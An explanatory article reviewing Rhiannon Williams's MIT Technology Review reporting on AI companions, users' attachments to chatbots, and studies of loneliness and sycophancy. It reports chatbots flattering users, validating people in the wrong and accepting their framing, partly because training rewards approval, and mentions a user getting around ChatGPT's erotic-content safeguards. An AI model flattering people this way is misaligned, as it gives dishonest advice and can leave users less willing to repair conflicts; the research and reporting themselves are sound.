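# Rhiannon Williams's reporting on AI companions and emotional ties to chatbots

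## Rhiannon Williams and the people who told her about their chatbots

Rhiannon Williams is a news reporter at MIT Technology Review, a magazine that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology owns. Between May 2024 and January 2026, she wrote a few stories about people who turn to chatbots for friendship, romance or support, and about the researchers who study them. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent replies to almost anything a person types.

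She came to the subject as a generalist. The magazine hired her in March 2022 from the i, a British national newspaper where she was technology correspondent, as Roush (2022) reported in *MIT Tech Review hires Williams as a reporter*. A festival speaker's page, SXSW London's *Rhiannon Williams*, adds an earlier job as a technology reporter at the Telegraph. She also writes The Download, the magazine's daily newsletter. Her stories on chatbots and feelings are these:

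- *AI models can outperform humans in tests to identify mental states* (May 2024), on whether language models can work out what people are thinking.
- *The AI relationship revolution is already here* (February 2025), six first-person accounts by users.
- *OpenAI has released its first research into how using ChatGPT affects people's emotional wellbeing* (March 2025).
- *This benchmark used Reddit's AITA to test how much AI models suck up to us* (May 2025). AITA is a forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly.
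- *It's surprisingly easy to stumble into a relationship with an AI chatbot* (September 2025), on a Reddit community for people with AI partners.
- An entry on AI companions in the magazine's list of breakthrough technologies for 2026 (January 2026).

Very little of this is Williams's own opinion. Most sentences in her news stories report what a researcher found or told her. The February 2025 feature is in the six users' own words, although she cut and arranged what they said. Editors usually write the headlines and subheadings. The Download newsletter needs the most care and is weak evidence of what Williams thinks, because an issue under her byline may summarise a colleague's story. One issue summarised a piece on the regulation of AI companionship by James O'Donnell, who covers AI for the magazine.

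### Companion apps, general-purpose chatbots and the feeling of being understood

Companion apps are chatbots that companies sell as a friend, a partner or a character to talk to. Well-known examples include Replika, Nomi and Character.AI. Prospect magazine sums up their offer as emotional support at any hour, "even romance and sex". Companies sell general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, for many tasks rather than as companions, but some people use them for company anyway.

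In Williams's March 2025 story, which Infotechzy reposted, Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, said that OpenAI set ChatGPT up as a productivity tool but people use it like a companion app anyway. The two labels therefore describe how a company sells a product and are a poor guide to how any particular customer uses it. Of the three chatbots named in the accounts that follow (Pi, Claude and ChatGPT), only Pi was built mainly for supportive conversation.

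People can feel understood by a chatbot partly because of how it produces its replies. A language model predicts, one small piece at a time, what text is likely to come next in the conversation. It learned to do this from human writing, including many consoling letters, advice columns and love scenes. When somebody types that they have had an awful day, a sympathetic reply is a likely continuation. Developers then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate warm, attentive answers well. Because each reply draws on the earlier conversation, the model can also bring up the exam or the difficult sister from twenty messages ago, which we would take as a sign of attention in a person.

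Much cruder software has had the same effect. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed and answering according to fixed rules. It could do little more than turn a statement back into a question. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that people still believed it deeply understood their problems. Pataranutaporn thinks it takes very little for people to believe there is somebody behind the screen.

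How much modern models understand is still an open question, and Williams's May 2024 story reported on one attempt to measure it. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues gave standard tests of this ability to 1,907 people and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. The tests included taking a hint, noticing that a character holds a false belief, and recognising irony.

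GPT-4 matched or beat the human participants on hints, false beliefs and misdirection. It did badly on faux pas, where a character says something hurtful without realising it, such as insulting the curtains to a friend who has just bought them. Llama 2 beat people only on the faux pas test. The researchers then wrote versions of the stories in which the character probably did know, and these showed that Llama 2 tended to answer that people don't know things, which happened to be correct on the original test. GPT-4, by contrast, often worked out what was going on but did not commit to a conclusion the story left unstated.

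All three models are now long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The Llama 2 result still matters when a user reports that a chatbot "got" them, because a chatbot can be right about someone's feelings just by routinely making that kind of remark. If it tells nearly everyone that they have a lot on their plate, it will be right about most of the people who come to it in distress.

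### Reshmi, Tim and the others

*The AI relationship revolution is already here* came out in mid-February 2025. Roberts (2025), in *The AI revolution is already here*, reproduced the magazine's weekly roundup on 16 February. The roundup led with the feature and included its subheading, which ends "We're never going back." That is a large prediction to base on six interviews, and the people interviewed are mostly more guarded.

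Reshmi, for example, talked to Pi when therapy was hard to get. The startup Inflection AI had launched the chatbot in 2023 as a kind and supportive conversational partner. She used Pi less after she found a therapist.

Reshmi relied on Pi less once a human professional became available, which runs against the common fear that people who find comfort in chatbots will come to prefer them to other people. I wouldn't conclude much more than that from her case, because at least two other explanations fit the same facts. Her worst stretch may have been passing anyway, or the novelty of Pi may have worn off. We also can't tell from her account whether Pi helped her in the meantime, because nobody knows how she would have done with a diary, or with nothing.

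Her story also depends on her eventually getting a therapist. For someone who never gets one, a stopgap chatbot becomes their only care, and the company that supplies it can change course. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, the company behind Pi. Pi's users had no say in this, though the chatbot stayed online.

Tim, who uses Claude, has noticed that it tends to agree with whoever is asking. So when he wants an opinion on his own situation, he asks on behalf of "a friend".

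This is a sensible response to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them when they shouldn't. If a model favours the person it is talking to, hiding which person that is ought to weaken the bias. But Tim still chooses which facts to include, so Claude judges the quarrel only on the "friend's" side of the story. A stricter version would be to describe the same dispute twice, once from each side, and see whether the verdict changes. Tim's account doesn't include that comparison, but it shows that an ordinary user had spotted the bias and was working around it months before Williams reported on researchers who measured it.

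Alina, Amir and Oren gave three of the six accounts. Alina uses AI but insists that it cannot replace human connection. The uses people describe vary widely and are often domestic: one man turns to a chatbot during disputes with his wife, and a French mother has one make up nightly stories for her son. Both bring a chatbot into an existing relationship rather than seeking the kind of companion Replika's makers have in mind, so what matters is how it affects that relationship. Williams hears from only one person in each relationship, and the wife's opinion of the arrangement would be worth having.

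### Ayrin and Leo

The sixth account is the one that other journalists took up. Ayrin, a nursing student who goes by her Reddit name, had set up a persona in ChatGPT that, she said, named itself Leo. Leo became her partner, though she told Williams that its love was more or less an illusion.

Those two statements don't contradict each other, because one is a belief about what the software is and the other describes her attachment, which was real whatever Leo was. Knowing how the software works does not seem to have protected her from getting attached. A month before Williams's feature, Kashmir Hill profiled Ayrin in The New York Times' *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025), where Ayrin said the relationship began as a fun experiment, "but then you start getting attached".

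To create Leo, Ayrin needed only ChatGPT's settings page for standing instructions, which the model receives with each new conversation. She told ChatGPT to respond as her boyfriend, to be dominant, possessive and protective, to balance sweet with naughty, and to end every sentence with an emoji. These details come from a later article by Hill, which the Oman Observer ran as *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025). At the height of the relationship, Ayrin spent up to 56 hours a week with Leo. Some of that time went to erotic chat, but Leo also helped her study for exams, go to the gym and get through awkward conversations.

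Hill's January profile includes three things that Williams's interview leaves out. One is that Ayrin was married.

Another is grief. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its "context window", and Ayrin's conversations with Leo filled it in about a week. She then had to start again with a version of Leo that had the same manner but had lost much of their shared history. According to the NZ Herald's version of the profile, she compared it to *50 First Dates*, a film in which a man courts a woman who keeps losing her memory.

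The last is a reply from OpenAI, whose spokeswoman told Hill that the company had instructed ChatGPT not to engage in erotic behaviour, that users could get around those safeguards, and that it was paying attention to interactions like Ayrin's as it shaped how the chatbot behaved. This admission shows that Leo's sexual side broke the company's stated rules, and that the company knew those rules could fail.

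Others have interpreted Ayrin's relationship with her chatbot very differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, lists People's *Woman Confesses She Spends $200 a Month to Flirt with AI Boyfriend* (2025) under a heading that describes a user who "reportedly developed emotional dependence" and mentions her grief when the context reset. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or stability so much that being without it causes distress. Ayrin did grieve, so the label is defensible, but the people who chose it were working from press reports, and Ayrin herself described the chatbot as a boyfriend.

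Ayrin's later experience fits neither version well. Hill wrote about her again in December 2025, in the article that the Oman Observer carried and FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025) excerpted. Ayrin said that Leo had become sycophantic that January. She had valued him partly because he would tell her when she was wrong, and now "it felt like 'anything goes.'" She asked how she could trust advice from something that said yes to everything. By the end of March she was barely using ChatGPT, but she kept paying $200 a month for it until she cancelled in June.

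Separate reporting by the Times supports Ayrin's account of the change in Leo. It found that OpenAI had altered ChatGPT early in 2025 to bring users back every day, and that the alterations had made it overly agreeable. Ayrin had noticed a real change in the product from long use alone. Heavy users may be rather good at noticing such changes, which is a reason to take first-person accounts seriously as evidence about the software as well as about the people.

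Ayrin says that a lot of things were happening at once when her relationship with Leo ended, so flattery alone doesn't explain it. She had founded a Reddit group for people with AI partners, and its members had become friends whose group chat was busy around the clock. Telling Leo about her day began to feel like a chore. She realised she had feelings for one of the new friends, a man who also had an AI partner, and she told her husband that she wanted a divorce. Her new relationship is mostly over the phone, and one call lasted more than 300 hours. She finds it "a little more tricky" than her relationship with Leo, because a man can think less of her for something she says.

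The chatbot led Ayrin to a set of human friends and to a partner she would otherwise not have met. But in the last year of her marriage, it also took up eight hours a day at its peak. The published accounts don't show what would have happened to the marriage without it. She gradually stopped using the app and could not remember when she had last opened it, so the fear that a user can't leave was not borne out in her case.

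### The limits of the format

Williams's six speakers are the best available authorities on what they did with their chatbots and how it felt. Surveys can count how many people use a chatbot for support, but they only cover questions their designers think of, and few designers would have thought to ask whether people pretend to be their own friend. The format also doesn't pair each speaker with an expert who explains what is wrong with them, so Ayrin can say that the love is an illusion before anyone else does.

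The drawback is that no one in the feature challenges its claims. No psychologist comments on Reshmi's use of Pi in place of treatment, and there is no reply from Inflection, Anthropic or OpenAI. Hill's single question to OpenAI shows how much such a reply can add. The people featured were also willing to tell a magazine about their private lives, and anyone whose experience had left them ashamed or unwell was less likely to volunteer. Six such accounts can show that a kind of use exists but not how common it is, and they are close to useless for judging whether chatbots do more good than harm to their users overall.

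Interviews also go out of date, and this one did so quickly. In March 2025, around the time Ayrin was drifting away from Leo, Williams took part in a session of Roundtables, the magazine's online discussions for subscribers. In August she was the guest on the second of two episodes about AI and relationships on Endless Thread, a podcast from the Boston public radio station WBUR. The episode page, WBUR's *From bedtime stories to couples therapy*, opens with the question of what happens when we "outsource" our most personal moments to machines. That loaded verb is the station's and isn't evidence of Williams's view. The page then describes one of her interviewees, in the present tense, as a nursing student who calls her AI companion her "boyfriend", although Ayrin had cancelled her subscription two months earlier.

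## Two studies she reported on loneliness and flattery

In March 2025, a month after her feature came out, Williams reported on two studies of how common emotional use of ChatGPT is and how it affects people. OpenAI had analysed how people were already using the product, and the MIT Media Lab had run a four-week experiment with 981 people. The same eleven researchers wrote both papers, and four of them worked for OpenAI.

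### How rare emotional use is

Williams reported that OpenAI analyzed close to 40 million interactions, a figure similar to the one in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The analysis covered far fewer conversations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on just over 3 million conversations, so the larger figure counts each conversation about twelve times on average. A classification is a language model's answer to one question about a conversation, such as whether the user sounds lonely or whether ChatGPT called them "honey".

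The conversations all took place in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, and no human read them. The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on at least one day. They also showed both groups a short pop-up survey and got 4,076 replies.

Even among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional conversations were concentrated in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they made up more than half of what they said to ChatGPT. Williams led her story with this finding. Emotional conversations are probably even rarer in typed chats, because in an earlier sample most classifiers fired three to ten times as often on voice conversations as on text. Still, ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so one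 user in a thousand would be more than 400,000 people.

Kate Devlin, whom Williams interviewed for the story, doubted that emotion classifiers capture what a conversation means to someone. A transcript of Ayrin revising for exams with Leo, for example, would probably look like homework, even though she regarded Leo as her boyfriend.

Phang and colleagues partly checked their classifiers against a survey. Users who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend also set off the classifiers more often, though only about 400 people had both answered the survey and conversed mostly in English. So the classifiers do detect affection that people put into words, but they can't detect an attachment that nobody mentions. "Few users engage emotionally" therefore means that few users show emotional engagement in a way the software can recognise.

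### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, a randomised trial that assigned participants to different versions of ChatGPT. Some could only type, while others heard a neutral, professional voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging one.

The study also randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of conversation. One group got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, another got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the third talked about whatever they liked. Combined with the three versions, this made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each. Everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and those who finished received $100.

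The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of someone's life. The table gives the main regression coefficients from March 2025. Each shows how final scores differed after allowing for starting scores, age, gender and the other factors in the table.

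| Outcome (scale) | More daily use | Neutral voice, against text | Engaging voice, against text | Personal topics, against free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | −0.05 | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

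These numbers are small. The coefficient for loneliness at the start of the trial was 0.88, so people's initial loneliness was by far the best predictor of their loneliness after four weeks.

The voice and topic results also disappeared in a revised version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, in which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. One possible reason is that the March analysis held usage time constant. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day on average, against 4.35 for people who typed, so the analysis compared unusually keen typists with fairly ordinary talkers. That can produce a difference between groups even if the voice itself had no effect.

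### What the correction changed

Williams's story also highlighted differences between men and women. Women socialised slightly less than men after using ChatGPT for four weeks. People whose ChatGPT voice was of the opposite gender ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot.

The first version of the story said that participants had set the gender of the voice. MIT Technology Review later corrected the story to say that the researchers had assigned it. They randomly gave each participant in the voice conditions either Ember, which sounds like a man, or Sol, which sounds like a woman.

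If people had picked their own voices, a lonely man who wanted something like a girlfriend might well have chosen Sol. He would then have appeared in the results as a lonely man with a female voice, whatever effect the voice had on him. Because the voices were assigned at random, lonely men were as likely to get Ember as Sol, so a difference at the end is much better evidence that the pairing of voice and listener had some effect.

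The correction therefore made the finding look stronger than it had in the original story, but there are other reasons to be careful with it. The researchers had not registered voice gender as a question in advance, and a team that looks at many possible patterns will find some by luck. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial, so the randomly assigned groups may no longer have been balanced by the end. Given what happened to the other voice results, somebody should repeat this one before anyone designs a product around it.

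The difference between men and women is even weaker evidence about ChatGPT's effects. Researchers can't randomly assign gender, and the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the women might have socialised less that month even without using one.

### Does heavier use make people lonelier?

Bloomberg's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* opened with a different result from the same research, that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and to see less of other people. This finding has held up better than the gender differences, because the link between heavy use and worse outcomes remained in the revised paper.

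This does not show that heavy use causes loneliness. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to keep talking, so the trial is no better than a survey on this point. Loneliness may lead people to talk to ChatGPT for longer. There is weak evidence of this in the data, as people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse one). Something else, such as a break-up, may also cause both. In the Bloomberg report excerpted in the MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

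The link is also modest. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time accounts for under 5% of the variation between people. Even the trial's "heavy" users spent far less time with ChatGPT than Ayrin, who at her peak spent eight hours a day with Leo. The average participant used it for 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about people like her.

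Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but Fang and colleagues had no chatbot-free group, so they could not rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause. Other researchers have since included such a group in their experiments. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships.

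In an experiment, first-term university students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks became about 9% less lonely, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Loneliness fell by about 2% among those who messaged a chatbot, the same as among those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Ruo-Ning Li, the study's lead author, suspects that reciprocity explains the difference, since people can't give anything back to a chatbot.

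Press coverage has sometimes overstated these findings. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a Fortune article, says in its headline that research suggests chatbots won't cure loneliness, and both experiments support that. But a photo caption in the article says research indicates that chatbots increase loneliness, which neither experiment found.

### Confiding in a companion app

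Most people in the OpenAI and MIT trial had never used a companion app, but *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, which Nature Human Behaviour published in August 2026, is about people who had. According to the preprint, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Stanford researchers surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom donated a total of 4,363 chat sessions.

People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use the app for companionship, and those who did reported lower well-being. The link was stronger among intensive users and among those who confided more. Stanford University (2026) highlighted the finding on confiding because opening up to other people tends to go with feeling better. Some intensive users did well, though, especially those who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful.

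This is also a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, because people in trouble have more to confide. The randomised trial is a rough test of this, since it had some people talk about personal matters every day, and the revised analysis found no significant harm from that. But talking about gratitude for five minutes is very different from telling a companion something you have told nobody else, so it is still unclear whether confiding itself does harm.

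### Elephant and the difficult coworker

In May 2025 Williams wrote about sycophancy, which researchers had mostly tested with facts. For example, they would tell a model that Nice is the capital of France and see whether it agreed. Sycophancy is harder to test in personal advice, because there is often no claim that anyone can look up.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks, "How do I approach my difficult coworker?" A reply with five tips for handling difficult people accepts the user's word that the coworker is the problem. Myra Cheng, a Stanford researcher, and her co-authors call this social sycophancy. They define it as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image people try to maintain in front of others. A chatbot can protect it by praising the user or by holding back a correction.

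For their test, Elephant, the researchers gave eight models 3,027 requests for advice and compared the replies with people's answers. GPT-4o did the scoring, after the researchers had checked its judgements against those of three human annotators. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for humans. They accepted the user's framing in 90% of cases, compared with 60% for humans, and used hedged, indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%.

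The researchers also gave the models 4,000 posts from Reddit's AITA forum. The models approved of the poster's behaviour in 42% of cases where the top-voted comment had found the poster at fault. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree in a park because there were no bins, and GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up.

The human figures come from strangers online, who can be brusque. One told a person with depression and social anxiety to start making gratitude lists, and offered no sympathy. A friend would probably have been kinder, so part of the 54-point gap in validation comes from strangers being less polite. The framing result is more worrying, even though the gap is smaller, because advice that starts from a false premise can do harm even when it is polite.

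A model with a low sycophancy score can still be too harsh. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrongly approved of only 18% of the at-fault posters, the lowest rate of the eight models, but it also condemned 47% of the posters whom Reddit had cleared.

The later version of *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven models, including GPT-5. The main figures are almost unchanged, at 72% against 22% for validation and 88% against 60% for framing. The important change is in the moral test. A model that excuses the man with the rubbish bags might have laxer standards than Reddit, which wouldn't be flattery. So the researchers took conflicts in which Reddit had sided with the poster, had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's side, and gave the models both versions. On average, the models told both parties they were in the right in 48% of conflicts, a result that no moral standard,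 lax or strict, would produce. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the smallest Llama model.

### Why training rewards flattery, and why it is hard to undo

Cheng says chatbots flatter users because developers train them on users' approval, which flattery wins. In the usual method, people choose between two answers to the same message. They never find out what happened to someone who acted on one. If they even slightly prefer replies that take the user's side, many thousands of comparisons will push the model towards such replies.

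Cheng and colleagues found that preference in collections of ratings that developers use for training. Among answers to advice questions, 38% of the preferred ones contained emotional validation, against 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred answers were also more indirect. But this five-point difference is much smaller than the fifty-point gap between the models and people, so either training amplifies it a great deal or something else contributes. The ratings showed no significant preference for answers that accept the user's framing. Approval may explain why chatbots are so soothing, but it doesn't yet explain why they accept a user's premise that a coworker is difficult.

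The attempted fixes achieved little. The most effective in 2025 was adding a sentence that asked for direct advice, even if critical. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the AITA posts from 72% to 75%. It cut one Llama model's wrongful approval from 34% to 8%, but the model then condemned 77% of the innocent posters, up from 38%, so it became harsher but no better at telling who was at fault. None of the fixes outperformed the unmodified Claude or Gemini.

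For the later version, the researchers rewrote questions in the third person, much as Tim asks on behalf of "a friend". On posts where the user was at fault, GPT-4o's validation rate fell from 76 points above the human rate to 32 points above it. Its acceptance of the user's framing rose slightly, and it still sided with both parties in 35% of conflicts, down from 40%. Extra training reduced validation and hedging in a small Llama model, but also did little to reduce its acceptance of users' framing.

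### Newer models, and what flattery does to people

Developers have since replaced all the models that Williams wrote about. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran parts of Elephant that November on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They sent the same questions through the consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that software developers use. The public mostly uses the apps, but 96% of the 113 sycophancy studies in a recent review relied mainly on the programming interfaces.

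The apps were generally more sycophantic than the programming interfaces. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times higher in the app, which would raise a 30% rate to about 76%. DeepSeek was a large exception, siding with both parties in 43% of conflicts in its app and 82.3% through the programming interface. Sycophancy did not disappear with the 2025 models, and the older percentages may well understate how often ordinary users got sycophantic replies.

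Elephant measures what chatbots write, and Cheng next studied how sycophantic replies affect the people who read them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which Science published in March 2026, she and her colleagues had people discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict afterward, though the result doesn't show whether they actually apologized less often. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which is a likely reason for the difference.

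The same participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that trains its model on those ratings will get more of the sycophantic advice that left people less willing to reconcile.

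## Romantic relationships that began without being sought

On 24 September 2025, Williams wrote about people who had formed romantic relationships with chatbots after talking to them of their own accord, rather than at researchers' request as in those experiments. Her story opens with a woman who starts talking to a chatbot to get help with an art project and ends up introducing it to her friends and family as her new boyfriend.

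The story reports on *My Boyfriend is AI*, a 2025 preprint by Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues. They studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, an adults-only Reddit community that then had more than 27,000 members. Despite its name, the community also welcomes people with AI girlfriends and non-binary partners.

### How the researchers read the posts

The team collected the community's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and first sorted them by subject. Software turned each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings got similar numbers, and then grouped posts whose numbers were close. The team settled on six groups because adding more made the posts within each group only slightly more alike. Claude Sonnet 4 read samples from each group and proposed a title and summary, which the researchers checked.

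The same model then classified every post in 19 ways, such as how the relationship began and what harms the writer mentioned. The team checked the results by repeating the task with GPT-5-nano, and the two models agreed only moderately. Where a post could have several labels, the models agreed on about half of the labels that either one assigned. The team did not report comparing either model's labels with a human reader's, so small differences between the percentages below mean very little.

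### Rings, portraits and a change of model

The largest group of posts, about 20%, were pictures of members with their partners. One member's chatbot wrote a prompt for a picture for their two-month anniversary, and the resulting image had two left arms and the greeting "HAP-PHAY". Other groups covered techniques for using ChatGPT (18%), dating and romance (17%), model updates (17%), introductions of new partners (16%) and mutual support (12%).

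Some members have got engaged or married. One wrote that a chatbot called Kasper had proposed after five months, and that Kasper had chosen the ring from photos of some the member found online. Others wear wedding rings or carry merchandise of the characters their partners are based on.

The posts about updates are less cheerful. A partner on ChatGPT depends on the user's instructions and saved memories, and on OpenAI's underlying model. OpenAI can replace that model overnight, and the same instructions then produce a different manner. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. One member, ten months into a marriage, wrote that they could not stop crying after an "AI husband" rejected them for the first time. Another had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to the old model. Other members kept logs of important conversations, or had the chatbot describe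 its own style so that they could paste the description into its successor.

The reaction spread well beyond this community. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. But according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the company later announced that software developers would lose access to GPT-4o in February 2026.

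Lai points out that hashtag posts are a performance for an audience, so some of the grief may be exaggerated. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It analyses 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which by then had more than 75,000 members. The community's mood had been improving slightly before GPT-5 came out and deteriorated afterwards. Members did not choose the release date, so their personalities can't easily explain this change, but stricter safety limits and hostile visitors arrived in the same months and could also have contributed.

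A few people preferred the new model, and one was pleased that a companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Ayrin had left Leo because of similar flattery, so the same update may break some people's relationships and improve others.

### What the percentages count

Williams's story says 6.5% deliberately sought an AI companion, 25% described benefits, 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependence and 1.7% mentioned suicidal thoughts. All four figures match the preprint. They are shares of posts, though they sound like shares of the community's members, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues often write about them that way.

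| What the post said | Share of posts | Rough number | Posts that didn't address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer sought an AI companion | 6.5% | 98 | 1,254 gave no origin |
| Relationship began unintentionally | 10.2% | 154 | 1,254 gave no origin |
| Clear net benefit to the writer's life | 25.4% | 383 | 1,044 gave no overall effect |
| Clear net harm | 3.0% | 45 | 1,044 gave no overall effect |
| Emotional dependence | 9.5% | 143 | 1,069 mentioned no harm |
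| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% | 26 | 1,069 mentioned no harm |

One member may have written several posts. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and at that rate the 1,506 posts here would have come from fewer than 400 people.

What posts leave out is a bigger problem for these figures than double counting. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their overview that 71% "report no negative effects", but those posts just didn't mention any. They also describe 72.1% of users as single, although that figure includes everyone who said nothing about a human partner. Someone who posts an anniversary picture has no particular reason to mention a human partner or negative effects.

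A post that mentions suicidal thoughts doesn't show that a chatbot caused them. In 4.2% of posts, the writer credited an AI partner with helping them through a crisis.

### Does the headline follow?

Five posts in six don't describe how the relationship began, so the 6.5% figure for intentional relationships doesn't mean that more than nine in ten members fell into theirs by accident. Of the 252 or so posts that do describe it, 154 report an accidental start and 98 an intentional one, or roughly three to two. That majority is modest given how often the classifiers' results differ.

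Members also have a reason to prefer saying that their relationships began by accident. As Pataranutaporn and colleagues observe, a story of love that grew "organically" lets the teller come across as a sensible person who discovered something, rather than a lonely one who went looking for a substitute. The line between sought and unsought relationships is also unclear. Ayrin's looks deliberate because she typed instructions for a boyfriend into ChatGPT, but she expected a fun experiment and became attached.

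Still, unplanned relationships do happen. None of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed had been looking for romance. Three had started with practical tasks such as job applications, and four with writing or role-play.

The claim in Williams's headline that it is "easy" to stumble into a relationship with a chatbot is weakly supported. Testing it would require knowing how many people use chatbots for things like spreadsheets and art projects and never fall for them. A community for people with AI partners contains almost no such people.

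The sample is selective in other ways too. Top-ranked posts are those that members liked, and a community that exists to support AI relationships will probably like happy stories more than regretful ones. People who gave up on their chatbots have mostly stopped posting. ChatGPT was far more common than Replika (36.7% of posts against 1.6%), but that may partly be because Replika's users have their own subreddit.

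People in such communities also discuss things other than their own partners. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used language models to sort 5,504 posts from eight of these communities. Only 45% were about the writer's relationship with a chatbot, even though the search terms favoured posts about relationships and attachment. The Reddit studies are good evidence of what some adults do, what they value and how they talk about it, but they can't show how common any of this is among chatbot users in general.

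### How many people feel attached

Surveys can estimate how common such attachments are, though the answer depends heavily on the question. In Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, a poll of 1,000 US adults in November 2025, 6.4% said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with one, which would be about 17 million people. Even if all 27,000 of the subreddit's members lived in the United States, they would make up about one in 600 of that group.

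The 2026 surveys produced similar figures. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% use them for emotional support or advice. In May, Elon University surveyed 1,000 "AI companion users" for *The Rise of AI Companions*, a report with the same title as the Stanford preprint on Character.AI. These users made up 27% of adults who use the internet, but the definition was broad enough to include anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months.

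Of that group, 36% agreed that they felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, or about 10% of internet-using adults. Only 13% of the group agreed strongly, or between 3% and 4% of internet-using adults. Romantic chat was less common, at 9% of the group, or about 2% of internet-using adults.

Young people do not seem very different. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* reported on a US and UK survey by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli, in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. Yet fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt a bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

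At most about one adult in ten feels some attachment to a chatbot, and far fewer have one they would call a partner. A tenth of adults is a lot of people, but most of those who use a chatbot, even for company, don't become attached to it.

### Albrecht: a system good enough to "trick" people

Constanze Albrecht, an MIT Media Lab graduate student who co-wrote the preprint, drew a stronger conclusion. She told Williams that these systems are emotionally intelligent enough to "trick" people who only want information into forming emotional bonds, and that this could therefore happen to anyone who uses them normally.

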